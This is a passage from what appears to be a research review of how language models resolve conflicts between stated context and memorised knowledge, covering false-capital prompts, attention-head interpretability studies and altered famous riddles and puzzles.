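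This agrees with Xie and colleagues, but again the passage adds more than coherence. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the false sentence just once, every Pythia model followed it 85% to 97% of the time. They also tried putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. This raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the context from 29% to 93%, but it lowered the rate for some other models, by 28 points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 for the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A supporting passage reliably makes models more likely to follow the context, but the effect of simply adding text depends on the model.

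The wording of the question had the largest effect. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, it gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. With the same change, Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The effect was much smaller in the GPT-2 models, at 7 to 16 percentage points.

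"Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows, so a person might also take it as a cue to give the real capital. But when the prompt was cut to "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B still gave the memorised answer 71% of the time, and it is hard to argue that this wording calls for a different answer than the question does.

Counting only the model's top answer can make such swings look larger than the underlying change in its probabilities. Suppose the passage's answer, "London", is twice as likely as the remembered answer, "Warsaw", and the odds are the same for every other country in the test. The share of memorised answers is then 0%. If a new wording multiplies the odds of the remembered answer by 4, that answer becomes twice as likely as the passage's for every country, and the share rises to 100%. The shift in log-odds (base 10) is only 0.6. A model that rarely gives memorised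 answers in one format may therefore be close to switching, so its low rate is weak evidence of how it would respond to another format.

All of these prompts were raw text without the usual chat formatting, and the models could write at most ten tokens. Fouilhé and colleagues chose this setup to treat every model alike, and they acknowledge that it gave the reasoning models no room to reason. The results show how sensitive a model's immediate answer is to wording, but they are a poor guide to how often a deployed chatbot would make the error.

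### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflict the same and changed what the model had to do with it. One question was about the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believed that a boulder had made them, a plausible contradicting passage might blame Mars's gravity and an implausible one a witch's dance party. The researchers asked models to copy the sentence that answered the question, to answer from the passage alone, or to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Qwen2.5-14B's scores show the pattern:

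| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the answering sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer from memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

The first row measures how closely the copied words match an accepted sentence, and the other two give the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers, so scores can be compared only within a row. The conflict barely affects copying, but an implausible contradiction cuts accuracy by more than half when the model has to work out an answer from the passage. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, lost about 31 points on the same comparison.

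Only the middle row is relevant to overrides, because it is the only one where the instructions make the passage decisive. Even there, accuracy does not show whether the wrong choice was the remembered one. In the bottom row, the model makes the opposite error and follows a passage it should have ignored. GPT-5.2 was especially prone to this, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

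The pattern for passage-only answers does not hold in every test. In the main results, Mistral-7B scored 65.3% with an agreeing passage and 28.5% with a plausible contradiction. But in a separate test that varied how forcefully the instructions were worded, it scored higher with the contradiction (57.5%) than with the agreeing passage (44.8%). Sun and colleagues say the overall ordering stayed the same across these tests, but it changed in this case.

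The difference between copying and answering matters when diagnosing an override, because a model may locate and quote the deciding sentence but still not use it in its answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly quoted the words about the boy's father, then wrongly proposed that the boy had two fathers.

### A proposal to reconcile the findings

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the studies disagree because they examine different situations. When a model sees a single document, the document's coherence should decide whether the model accepts it. When the model's own knowledge is also explicitly a source, the outcome should depend on how well it knows the fact. When the task specifies which source to use, that should outweigh everything else.

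The tests used five models and 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model saw a one-sentence contradiction either before or after answering the question. When they saw it before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 99.1% and 98.4% of the time. When they saw it afterward, they did so 85.1% and 84.0% of the time, and the subject's popularity also mattered. Claude then adopted the false answer on 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects but 71.7% of those about well-known ones. How often people edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, had no additional effect, unlike the changeability that Augenstein describes. Jeripity Venkata suggests that this is because facts about creative works rarely change.

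In a further test on 100 of the questions, every model adopted the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When told to rely on their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 adopted it 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but Llama 4 Maverick still did so 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

These results support some parts of the proposal better than others:

- The claim about coherence remains untested, because every document was a single assertive sentence. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges this and rests the claim on the earlier studies, but overstates the gap between them. The paper gives Longpre and colleagues' rate of reliance on memory as about 47%, a figure that does not appear among their results. Llama also resisted well-known facts more than obscure ones when it had given no prior answer, which the proposal does not predict.
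- The claim about how well a model knows a fact has good support in four of the five models. The effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash was tiny and disappeared under some ways of counting unclear replies. It is also hard to separate knowledge from consistency here, since a model that has just given an answer may defend it because it is already in the conversation.
- The claim about tasks has the largest effects behind it, but the experiment changed only an explicit instruction. It shows that these models can usually follow an order about which source to trust. It does not show what they do when the task leaves this unsaid, as a riddle does.

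The proposal is useful as a warning against comparing rates from different set-ups. As a theory that predicts whether a model will follow the passage or its memory, it is only partly supported. One of its three parts has evidence, another has partial evidence, and the third has none.

### From one false sentence to a whole story

The sensitivity to wording should also apply to stories. If rephrasing a question can reverse a model's answer about a capital, then one version of an altered riddle is weak evidence of how the model treats the stated fact in general. Strength of memory probably matters in stories too. In most of these models, a passage is less likely to override a well-known fact than an obscure one, and the memorisation test in *The Riddle Riddle* suggests a similar effect.

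The error rates from the capitals experiment do not carry over to story templates. In that experiment, one statement conflicts with one remembered fact, and the model can follow the context by copying a name. A story template links many events and roles, so using a changed fact may mean revising what several of them imply. The kind of memory also differs. A model has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but it has learned nothing about the particular surgeon in a riddle. The statement that the surgeon is the boy's father conflicts only with the usual solution to that kind of question, and the frequency of single names is a poor guide to how strongly a model has learned such a solution.

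Altered puzzles are most like the edited passages that Xie and colleagues criticised, because both keep clues from the original. The London passage still mentioned the Washington Monument, and the altered surgeon riddle still has the accident, the refusal to operate and the question whose original answer was "the mother". Such clues are a flaw in a test of factual knowledge, but altered puzzles normally contain them. If they are what makes a model follow its memory, a famous puzzle with one changed detail should produce more overrides than an unusual story whose later events all follow from the unexpected fact.

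## How memory and context compete inside the network

Tests with false capitals show which answer a model gives, but not how the model produces it. With open models, researchers can also record the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer, then alter some of them to see whether the answer changes. Nearly all of this work uses fairly small models and answers of one or a few words.

### One conflicting prompt, step by step

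A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, might receive the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, in proportion to the weight each head gives each earlier token. An MLP layer then transforms the information at each position separately and supplies much of the recalled knowledge.

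Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. If x(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, then

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from the attention heads and m(l) from the MLP layer. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to give every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can split a word's score into contributions from individual heads and MLP layers, apart from a final rescaling. The difference between two words' logits is their log-odds, in natural logarithms.

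Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying adds 4 to the score of "London" and memory adds 3 to the score of "Warsaw". "London" then leads by 1, which gives it odds of about 2.7 to 1. If another head subtracts 1.5 from "London", "Warsaw" leads by 0.5, or about 1.6 to 1, even though its own score hasn't changed. A remembered answer can therefore win either because memory is strong or because something has lowered the copied answer's score.

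Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models, process such prompts. Among other methods, they used ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero and measuring how the answer's probability changes. Ablating the early MLP layers changed the probability a great deal, while ablating the late ones had little or no effect. At the final token, the attention heads in the middle and late layers mattered most.

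The researchers then blocked attention from the final token to particular words and found that it drew first on "capital" in the question, then on "Poland", and only later on the sentence with the false answer. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false city made the remembered city more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the remembered city less probable. This suggests that the false answer, "London", comes from its own token, while the remembered answer, "Warsaw", comes from the vector for "Poland", to which the early MLP layers have added stored information about the country.

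Attention heads can also supply stored knowledge, so memory and context are not cleanly divided between the MLP layers and the attention heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified a head in GPT-2 whose weights map some country names directly to their capitals.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used the logit lens to track the scores of the stated answer ("Google") and the memorized one ("Apple") through the model's 12 layers. The logit lens converts the vector after an intermediate layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last, and it can mislead, especially in early layers. Both scores rose through the network, and a clear gap opened between them after the fifth layer. The stated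 answer finished with the higher score on 96% of 10,000 prompts. At the final token, attention contributed more to its lead than the MLP layers did.

### The early account of memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues looked for individual heads responsible for each answer in Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads. They calculated how much each head's output favoured one city's logit over the other's. They used the name "memory heads" for those that consistently favoured the remembered city and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the stated one. Others call the second group "context heads".

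Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the context from 26% to 86%, and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. The model also no longer relied on memory more for countries that are common in its training text. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's effect instead of just removing it, so the head's output now counts against the answer it used to support. Strengthening the same head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

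The head's weights mostly promoted words related to geography. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, the model gave both the stated and the remembered answers less often. The head therefore looks more like a source of geographical knowledge than a general switch between memory and context.

Jin and colleagues used path patching to isolate each head's effect. They ran the model on the original prompt and recorded every head's output, then did the same with the false city replaced by a meaningless placeholder. In a third run, they used the original prompt again but gave one head its output from the placeholder run and held all the others at their original outputs, so any change in the scores had to come from that head.

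Jin and colleagues removed the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. Across eight models, this raised the average share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing a different set raised the share of stated capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%. They concluded that memory heads and context heads probably play mutually exclusive roles. Removing heads chosen for their effect on capitals also affected other kinds of fact, though less consistently. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a dataset that asked for countries.

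Ortu and colleagues found that some attention heads help the remembered answer indirectly, by lowering the score of the false answer in the prompt, like the head that subtracts 1.5 in the example. Two such heads in GPT-2 small, which attended mainly to the false answer, provided about 70% of attention's total support for the remembered answer. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

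### Whether the heads trace facts or only copies

If such heads suppress false statements in particular, the network must somehow be checking the prompt against memory. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and less than 70% of the time when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, usually writing "the" or "also" instead. Strengthening heads that suppress only falsehoods should not reduce accuracy here, so these heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

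The reproduction also casts doubt on how much memory the earlier intervention had restored. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was part of the subject's name, as in a question about who developed the "Apple A5". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the correct answer for 71% of these prompts but 23% of the rest. For another 45% of the rest, it gave neither the stated nor the correct answer. Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 may therefore have been copying from another part of the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of remembered answers on prompts without such a hint rose from about 30% to about 40%, so the intervention did restore some memory in that model.

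The wording of the false statement affected GPT-2's answers even without any intervention. The model gave the correct answer for 4% of prompts when both sentences had the same form, and for 22% when the false statement took the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." This is probably because the model tends to repeat a sentence's ending when the prompt repeats its opening. The question in a riddle or story seldom repeats the wording of the deciding fact, so this kind of copying probably does less to help the model use that fact.

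### Heads that change role

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* challenges the division into memory heads and context heads. The researchers gave Gemma, a small Google model, false information about capitals, either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage supporting the same false answer. They removed heads one at a time and selected the four whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer in the single-sentence test. By the usual reasoning, these are memory heads, though the paper's table calls them context heads. The numbers below are changes in probability after removing each head.

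| Head removed | Stated answer, single sentence | Remembered answer, single sentence | Stated answer, passage | Remembered answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the prompt included the passage, removing either of the last two heads had the opposite effect and favored the remembered answer. A head's output depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so the same head can support memory in one prompt and context in another.

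The benefits of removing individual heads did not add up either. In the passage test, the remembered answer started with a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Fouilhé and colleagues take these results to mean that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably. They call the change between the two kinds of conflict slight, which is debatable, since a supporting passage also has a large effect on models' answers. Still, a label that holds for only one way of presenting a false fact is a poor guide to what a head does in general.

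Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, give some support to a weaker version of the division. They searched for circuits (sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour) in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. When the model answered from the context, replacing the outputs of about ten attention heads with those from an unrelated prompt cut the answer's probability below 5%. Answering from memory involved more than thirty heads, and the MLP layers mattered more. The two circuits overlapped little.

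To make the models answer from memory, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the passage with something far from it in meaning, such as a dash. The experiment therefore shows which components supply a remembered answer when the text offers no plausible alternative, but not how a remembered answer overrides a plausible one in the text. They also found something closer to an override. Some attention heads still gave high weight to the answer in the context when the model answered from memory, so attention to a stated fact does not guarantee that the model will use it.

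### Copying against recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to use a single vector to make models either ignore or copy a false answer. They collected sentences that mentioned a false answer in passing and sentences that stated it as the answer to a question. They then subtracted the average internal activity for the second group from that for the first. The resulting vector represents treating the answer as irrelevant, so adding it should lead a model to ignore the false answer, and subtracting it should lead the model to copy it.

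The researchers tested Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. When the context firmly stated a false answer, the models almost never gave the true one. Adding 30 times the vector at the false answer's position raised correct answers to as much as 66% in Gemma2, about 74% in T5Gemma and 36% in OLMo. Subtracting only 3 times the vector was enough to induce copying from a vague context. This worked at the false answer, the subject or the final token, whereas inducing recall worked only at the false answer and made the text less fluent.

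"Easier" here means that a smaller change was enough and that it worked in more places, not that it succeeded more often. The paper gives 34% both as Gemma2's peak rate of induced copying and as its rate of recall before the change, so the size of the copying effect is unclear. The instructions also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may have made copying easier to induce. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have shaped their results.

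Other methods give mixed support for the asymmetry. Yu and colleagues also had more success pushing Pythia towards the context than towards memory, but Jin and colleagues, by removing attention heads, moved their eight models almost as far in one direction as in the other. The asymmetry may therefore depend on the intervention as well as the network.

Measurements in Gemma2 suggest that the vector promotes recall by shifting attention. After the researchers added it at the false answer, later layers attended less to that word and more to the subject of the question, and the true answer then overtook the false one. Adding the vector at the final token did not restore the true answer, apparently because the network had already selected the answer from the context.

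### Why text and images give different results

Timing also seems to explain a difference between named and pictured subjects. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven models a false statement in text, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and then asked about the subject by name or with a picture. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country for 2% of buildings when they were named and 83% when they were pictured. For artists' names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 4% with named subjects to 52% with pictured ones. The gap was often absent for birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed no consistent gap in the same direction.

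To find the cause, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement, which made the remembered answer much more probable. With the block still in place, they restored the MLP outputs recorded in a normal run, and most of this increase disappeared. So the false statement normally seems to suppress the remembered answer largely by weakening what the MLP layers add to the subject's vector. Ortu and colleagues found a larger role for attention, but the findings can be reconciled because their study measured contributions at the final token, whereas this suppression happens earlier, at the subject.

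With pictures, blocking attention had little effect, which suggests that the statement was doing little to suppress the remembered answer. Paraselli and colleagues reasoned that the network needs several layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then the MLP layers have already added the remembered fact. To test this, they inserted the picture's vectors from a later layer into the first layer. Remembered answers then fell to near the rate for named subjects. This is good evidence that timing matters, although the later vectors may also carry other information that the early ones lack.

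Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably close the gap in remembered answers between named and pictured subjects. In Ministral-3-8B, it cut remembered answers by about 29 percentage points for both, which left the gap at 31 points. In Gemma-3-12B, the gap narrowed only because the model gave more remembered answers about named subjects. One of the prompts included an instruction to use both the context and the model's own knowledge, so these were not strict tests of overrides.

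### Components tied to narrative

All of these experiments concern isolated facts. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for components whose activity rose with narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story. They scored narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5, for characters who act and feel, a clear sequence of events and a vivid world.

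The clearest effects came from features found with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many patterns. The researchers disabled 2,529 of these features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of the total in each model. Predictions then worsened most for strongly narrative texts. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama wrote repair instructions if its character-related features were disabled.

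Before ablation, Gemma scored 82.7% and Llama 85.0% in English on a test that asks for the coherent ending to a four-sentence story. Ablating the features lowered accuracy by 9.1 points more in Gemma and 6.4 points more in Llama than ablating the same number of random features. On science questions with no story, ablating them had no more effect than ablating random ones. These sets of features therefore contribute to completing stories, but it is less clear that they represent narrative itself, because some appear from their automatically generated descriptions to respond to punctuation and sentence endings.

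A circuit specific to template overrides would favour the usual ending even when the text rules it out, and removing it should make the model more faithful to the text. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but they used three benchmarks related to confabulation, the invention of plausible details. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with removing random features.

| Benchmark | What the model should prefer | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
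|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A true answer over a common misconception | +2.8 points | +2.5 points |
| FaithDial | A reply that agrees with the supplied information | −2.0 points | −0.7 points |
| BEGIN | A reply that the supplied text supports | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |

The improvement on TruthfulQA fits the idea that narrative features encourage familiar falsehoods, but that test gives the model no text to contradict. FaithDial and BEGIN do, and the only clear change on them was that Gemma became less faithful. Perhaps the same features help a model both understand the text and continue it in the usual way, so removing them damages both. The researchers also removed hundreds or thousands of features at once, so the results cannot show what any one feature does. And they compared the probabilities of fixed replies rather than letting the models write their own.

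### From single words to whole stories

The causal evidence for this competition is fairly strong for one-word facts in the models tested. Changing a few attention heads, or the attention to one word, can switch whether the model answers from memory or from context, although the heads responsible vary with the subject and the wording. The idea that an altered riddle triggers the same competition is still a conjecture.

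The surgeon riddle probably differs from the capitals test, where copying a name is enough. In the riddle, the word "father" appears in both the original and the altered version, and copying it would give the wrong answer to the original. The model has to use the stated relationship between the surgeon and the boy, and a head that only repeats words cannot do that.

Memories may also be spread more widely across the network. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads reduced verbatim reproduction of memorised text by 44% to 94% in three models. Removing different sets of heads had this effect, which suggests that such memories do not depend on a small set of heads. A well-known riddle is probably stored in a similar way, but the study did not test whether removing heads helps a model detect an altered detail. It also left the role of the MLP layers for later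 work.

Path patching could test the conjecture. Researchers would need an altered riddle that a model answers incorrectly and an unfamiliar story with the same family relationship that it answers correctly. They could then copy the activity of chosen components from the story into the riddle and see whether the answer changes from "his mother" to "his father". Copying the same activity into the original riddle should leave the answer as "his mother" if the components carry the stated relationship, but not if they only make "father" more likely everywhere.

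## Well-known puzzles with one condition changed

To trace an override inside a network, researchers would need puzzles that models get wrong because the puzzles resemble famous ones. Several hundred candidates already exist. In each, the famous original is the template and the changed condition is the stated fact. So far, researchers have mostly used these puzzles to measure how often commercial models answer correctly.

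### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would be enough. They gave all 60 versions to nine models ten times each, producing 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 240. The researchers report that no response used reasoning mode, though they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings.

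In the altered cowboy riddle, the man arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. A model that still answers that the horse is called Sunday is following the template, but it hasn't contradicted the text. The researchers had planned to mark this answer wrong but later decided to accept any answer on their list that solved the riddle logically. Their main results use this more lenient scoring.

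Other pairs are closer to true tests of an override. In one riddle, three girls share an umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. The altered version gives them three umbrellas on "a rainy walk", which rules out the original answer. But in another, a boy wins a bet that he can stay underwater for ten minutes by holding a container of water over his head. In the altered version, he only has to hold his breath underwater for one minute. Using the container is still possible but no longer necessary, and it is scored as an error. The error rate on altered riddles therefore includes some answers that are possible but needlessly elaborate, as well as overrides.

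On average, the models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while people answered 50.5% and 80.5%. The models' figures in the table are statistical estimates that allow for differences between riddles, so they don't average to exactly these numbers.

| | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles | Inventive answers to altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
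| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1% | 53.4% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 77.8% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% |

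A single score for all 60 riddles would have hidden the difference between models and people, since the models averaged 67.9% overall and people 65.8%. It would also have hidden that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on genuine riddles and the worst on altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both. A model that took every riddle literally could score well on the altered ones but would fail the genuine ones, so literal reading cannot explain Gemini's result. The individual figures are imprecise because they are based on only 30 riddles. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Opus on the altered riddles runs from 19.5% to 43.3%.

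The human figures come from 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles with no time limit. The researchers excluded eight answers where the participant already knew the riddle. In the remaining answers, participants solved only half of the genuine riddles, so most of them probably had no template to follow when they read an altered one. The results are good evidence that the altered riddles are easy to understand, but weaker evidence that people are better than models at avoiding a template. Testing that would require participants who know the originals by heart.

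The memorisation test links the models' errors to the originals more directly. The researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle to continue. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" All nine models continued one riddle, whose answer is an echo, almost word for word, but none could do this for some of the others. Models that reproduced more of the riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

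Better recall of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on that riddle and lower accuracy on its altered version. If a model would otherwise answer an altered riddle correctly half the time, the reported odds ratio implies that recalling the original one standard deviation better lowers this to about 43%. On an original riddle, the same improvement in recall raises accuracy from 85% to about 89%. These effects are modest, but their opposite directions are hard to explain by more capable models or easier riddles alone, which should raise both scores.

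### Four collections from 2025

For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 people collect simple puzzles in Chinese and change each one so that it needed a different method. The resulting collection, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. In one original puzzle, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong.

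In *Phantom Recall* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 famous puzzles. In one of the originals, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose at random to walk clockwise or anticlockwise. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible patterns, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the intended answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

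Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 competition-style maths problems and wrote 80 questions based on ten famous puzzles. One question changes Fibonacci's problem about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies by making the pair "permanently infertile". A reasoning model interpreted this as temporary infertility and produced the usual growing sequence.

The fourth collection contains the simplified puzzles from Malek and colleagues, including the one about chameleons.

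| Collection | What changed | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | A condition, so that the problem needs another method | 23 | Average accuracy on text problems fell from 73% to 21% |
| Malek and colleagues | A detail, so that the answer becomes obvious | 10 | Every model did worse, from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3 and from 79.4% to 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | A constraint or number, so that the answer changes | 11 | Near-perfect accuracy on the originals, but 22% to 60% on the variants |
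| Jang and colleagues | A condition, so that the solution changes | 7 pairs, each an ordinary model and a reasoning counterpart | 30% to 73% on the altered puzzles |

The percentages are not comparable between rows because the puzzles and models differ. They also include errors that may not come from following a familiar pattern. In RoR-Bench, 32 of the altered text problems have no solution, and a model may fail those because it seldom responds that a question is unanswerable. Some of the intended answers in *Phantom Recall* are debatable. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting its fur wet, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. A model that gives a different explanation may not be following a familiar puzzle.

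The four collections were made independently, in two languages, and still show the same pattern. Only the scores from Malek and colleagues show much about progress over time. On their simplified puzzles, the score for Google's models rose from 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What a reworded puzzle adds

The drop in accuracy from an original puzzle to its altered version is a poor measure of how much the familiar template hurts accuracy on the altered one. Memory of the original raises the score on the original and lowers the score on the altered version, so the drop combines both effects, along with any real difference in difficulty.

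Comparing the altered puzzles with the reworded ones from Malek and colleagues, such as the one about football fans, avoids this problem. Both versions have the same logic and easy answer, but only the altered one sounds like the famous puzzle.

On the 64 problems with all three versions, the nine models averaged 68% on the originals, 52% on the altered versions and 62% on the reworded ones. Scores fell 16 points from original to altered, but the familiar wording accounts for only about 11 of those points. OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher on the altered puzzles than on the originals, 75% against 73%, but the familiar wording still seems to have lowered its score, because it reached 80% on the reworded versions.

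This control has weaknesses too. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the new versions, which the researchers then checked and sometimes edited. The new wording could be clearer as well as less familiar. Scoring only the final answers also misses some of the template's influence. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered that all the animals could end up the same colour, but it reworked the original puzzle's proof instead of using the simpler argument that two equal groups can pair off.

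*The Riddle Riddle* has no reworded versions, so its 34-point gap between genuine and altered riddles is not a reliable measure of the template's effect.

### Whether reasoning mode helps

Results from 2025 conflict on whether writing out intermediate steps prevents these errors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on their variants. OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. o3 was right on 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o was right on only three that o3 got wrong. Google's and Anthropic's reasoning models also scored higher than the models they were compared with, by 10 and 8 points. But each comparison used two different models, and the reasoning model was usually newer or larger.

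Comparing the same model with reasoning mode off and on removes most of that problem.

| Model | Altered problems from | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yan and colleagues | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yan and colleagues | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 73.3% | 52.8% |
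| Qwen3-235B | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 67.7% | 37.2% |

Reasoning mode made almost no difference in three of these comparisons and made results considerably worse in the other three. In the last four rows, the prompt asked the models to reason step by step even with the mode off, so those rows compare a short written solution with a much longer one. The 80 questions also come from only ten famous puzzles, so a model that struggles with one puzzle can get several questions wrong.

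To see how the longer solutions go wrong, Jang and colleagues split each one into paragraphs. They used a measure of text similarity to decide whether each paragraph was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

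Accuracy changed little until this ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong solutions, contamination tended to increase as the text went on. This is consistent with a model reading the condition correctly at first and then drifting into the familiar solution, though similarity between paragraphs is only a rough indicator of what a model is doing. Some of the overlap is also harmless, because the altered problem shares much of its subject with the original.

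When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short and forced it to answer, its accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 29.6% to 51.5%. But its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. The closest results for mid-2026 models at their default reasoning settings come from questions like the car wash question, which don't state the deciding condition.

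### Whether the models are correcting a mistake

A serious objection to these results is that someone who sends a chatbot a famous puzzle with one word changed may well have misremembered or mistyped it. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of every 1,000 people who send such a puzzle made a mistake and the other 100 changed the word on purpose. A model that always solves the famous version then gives 900 people what they wanted. On this view, the test is at fault because it covers only the 100 who changed the word on purpose.

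Jang and colleagues found that some models' written solutions dismissed an unusual condition as a typo or a translation mistake, a pattern they call input distrust. In the ants puzzle, one model wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". This is a sensible reading of an odd phrase, and many people would probably make the same correction.

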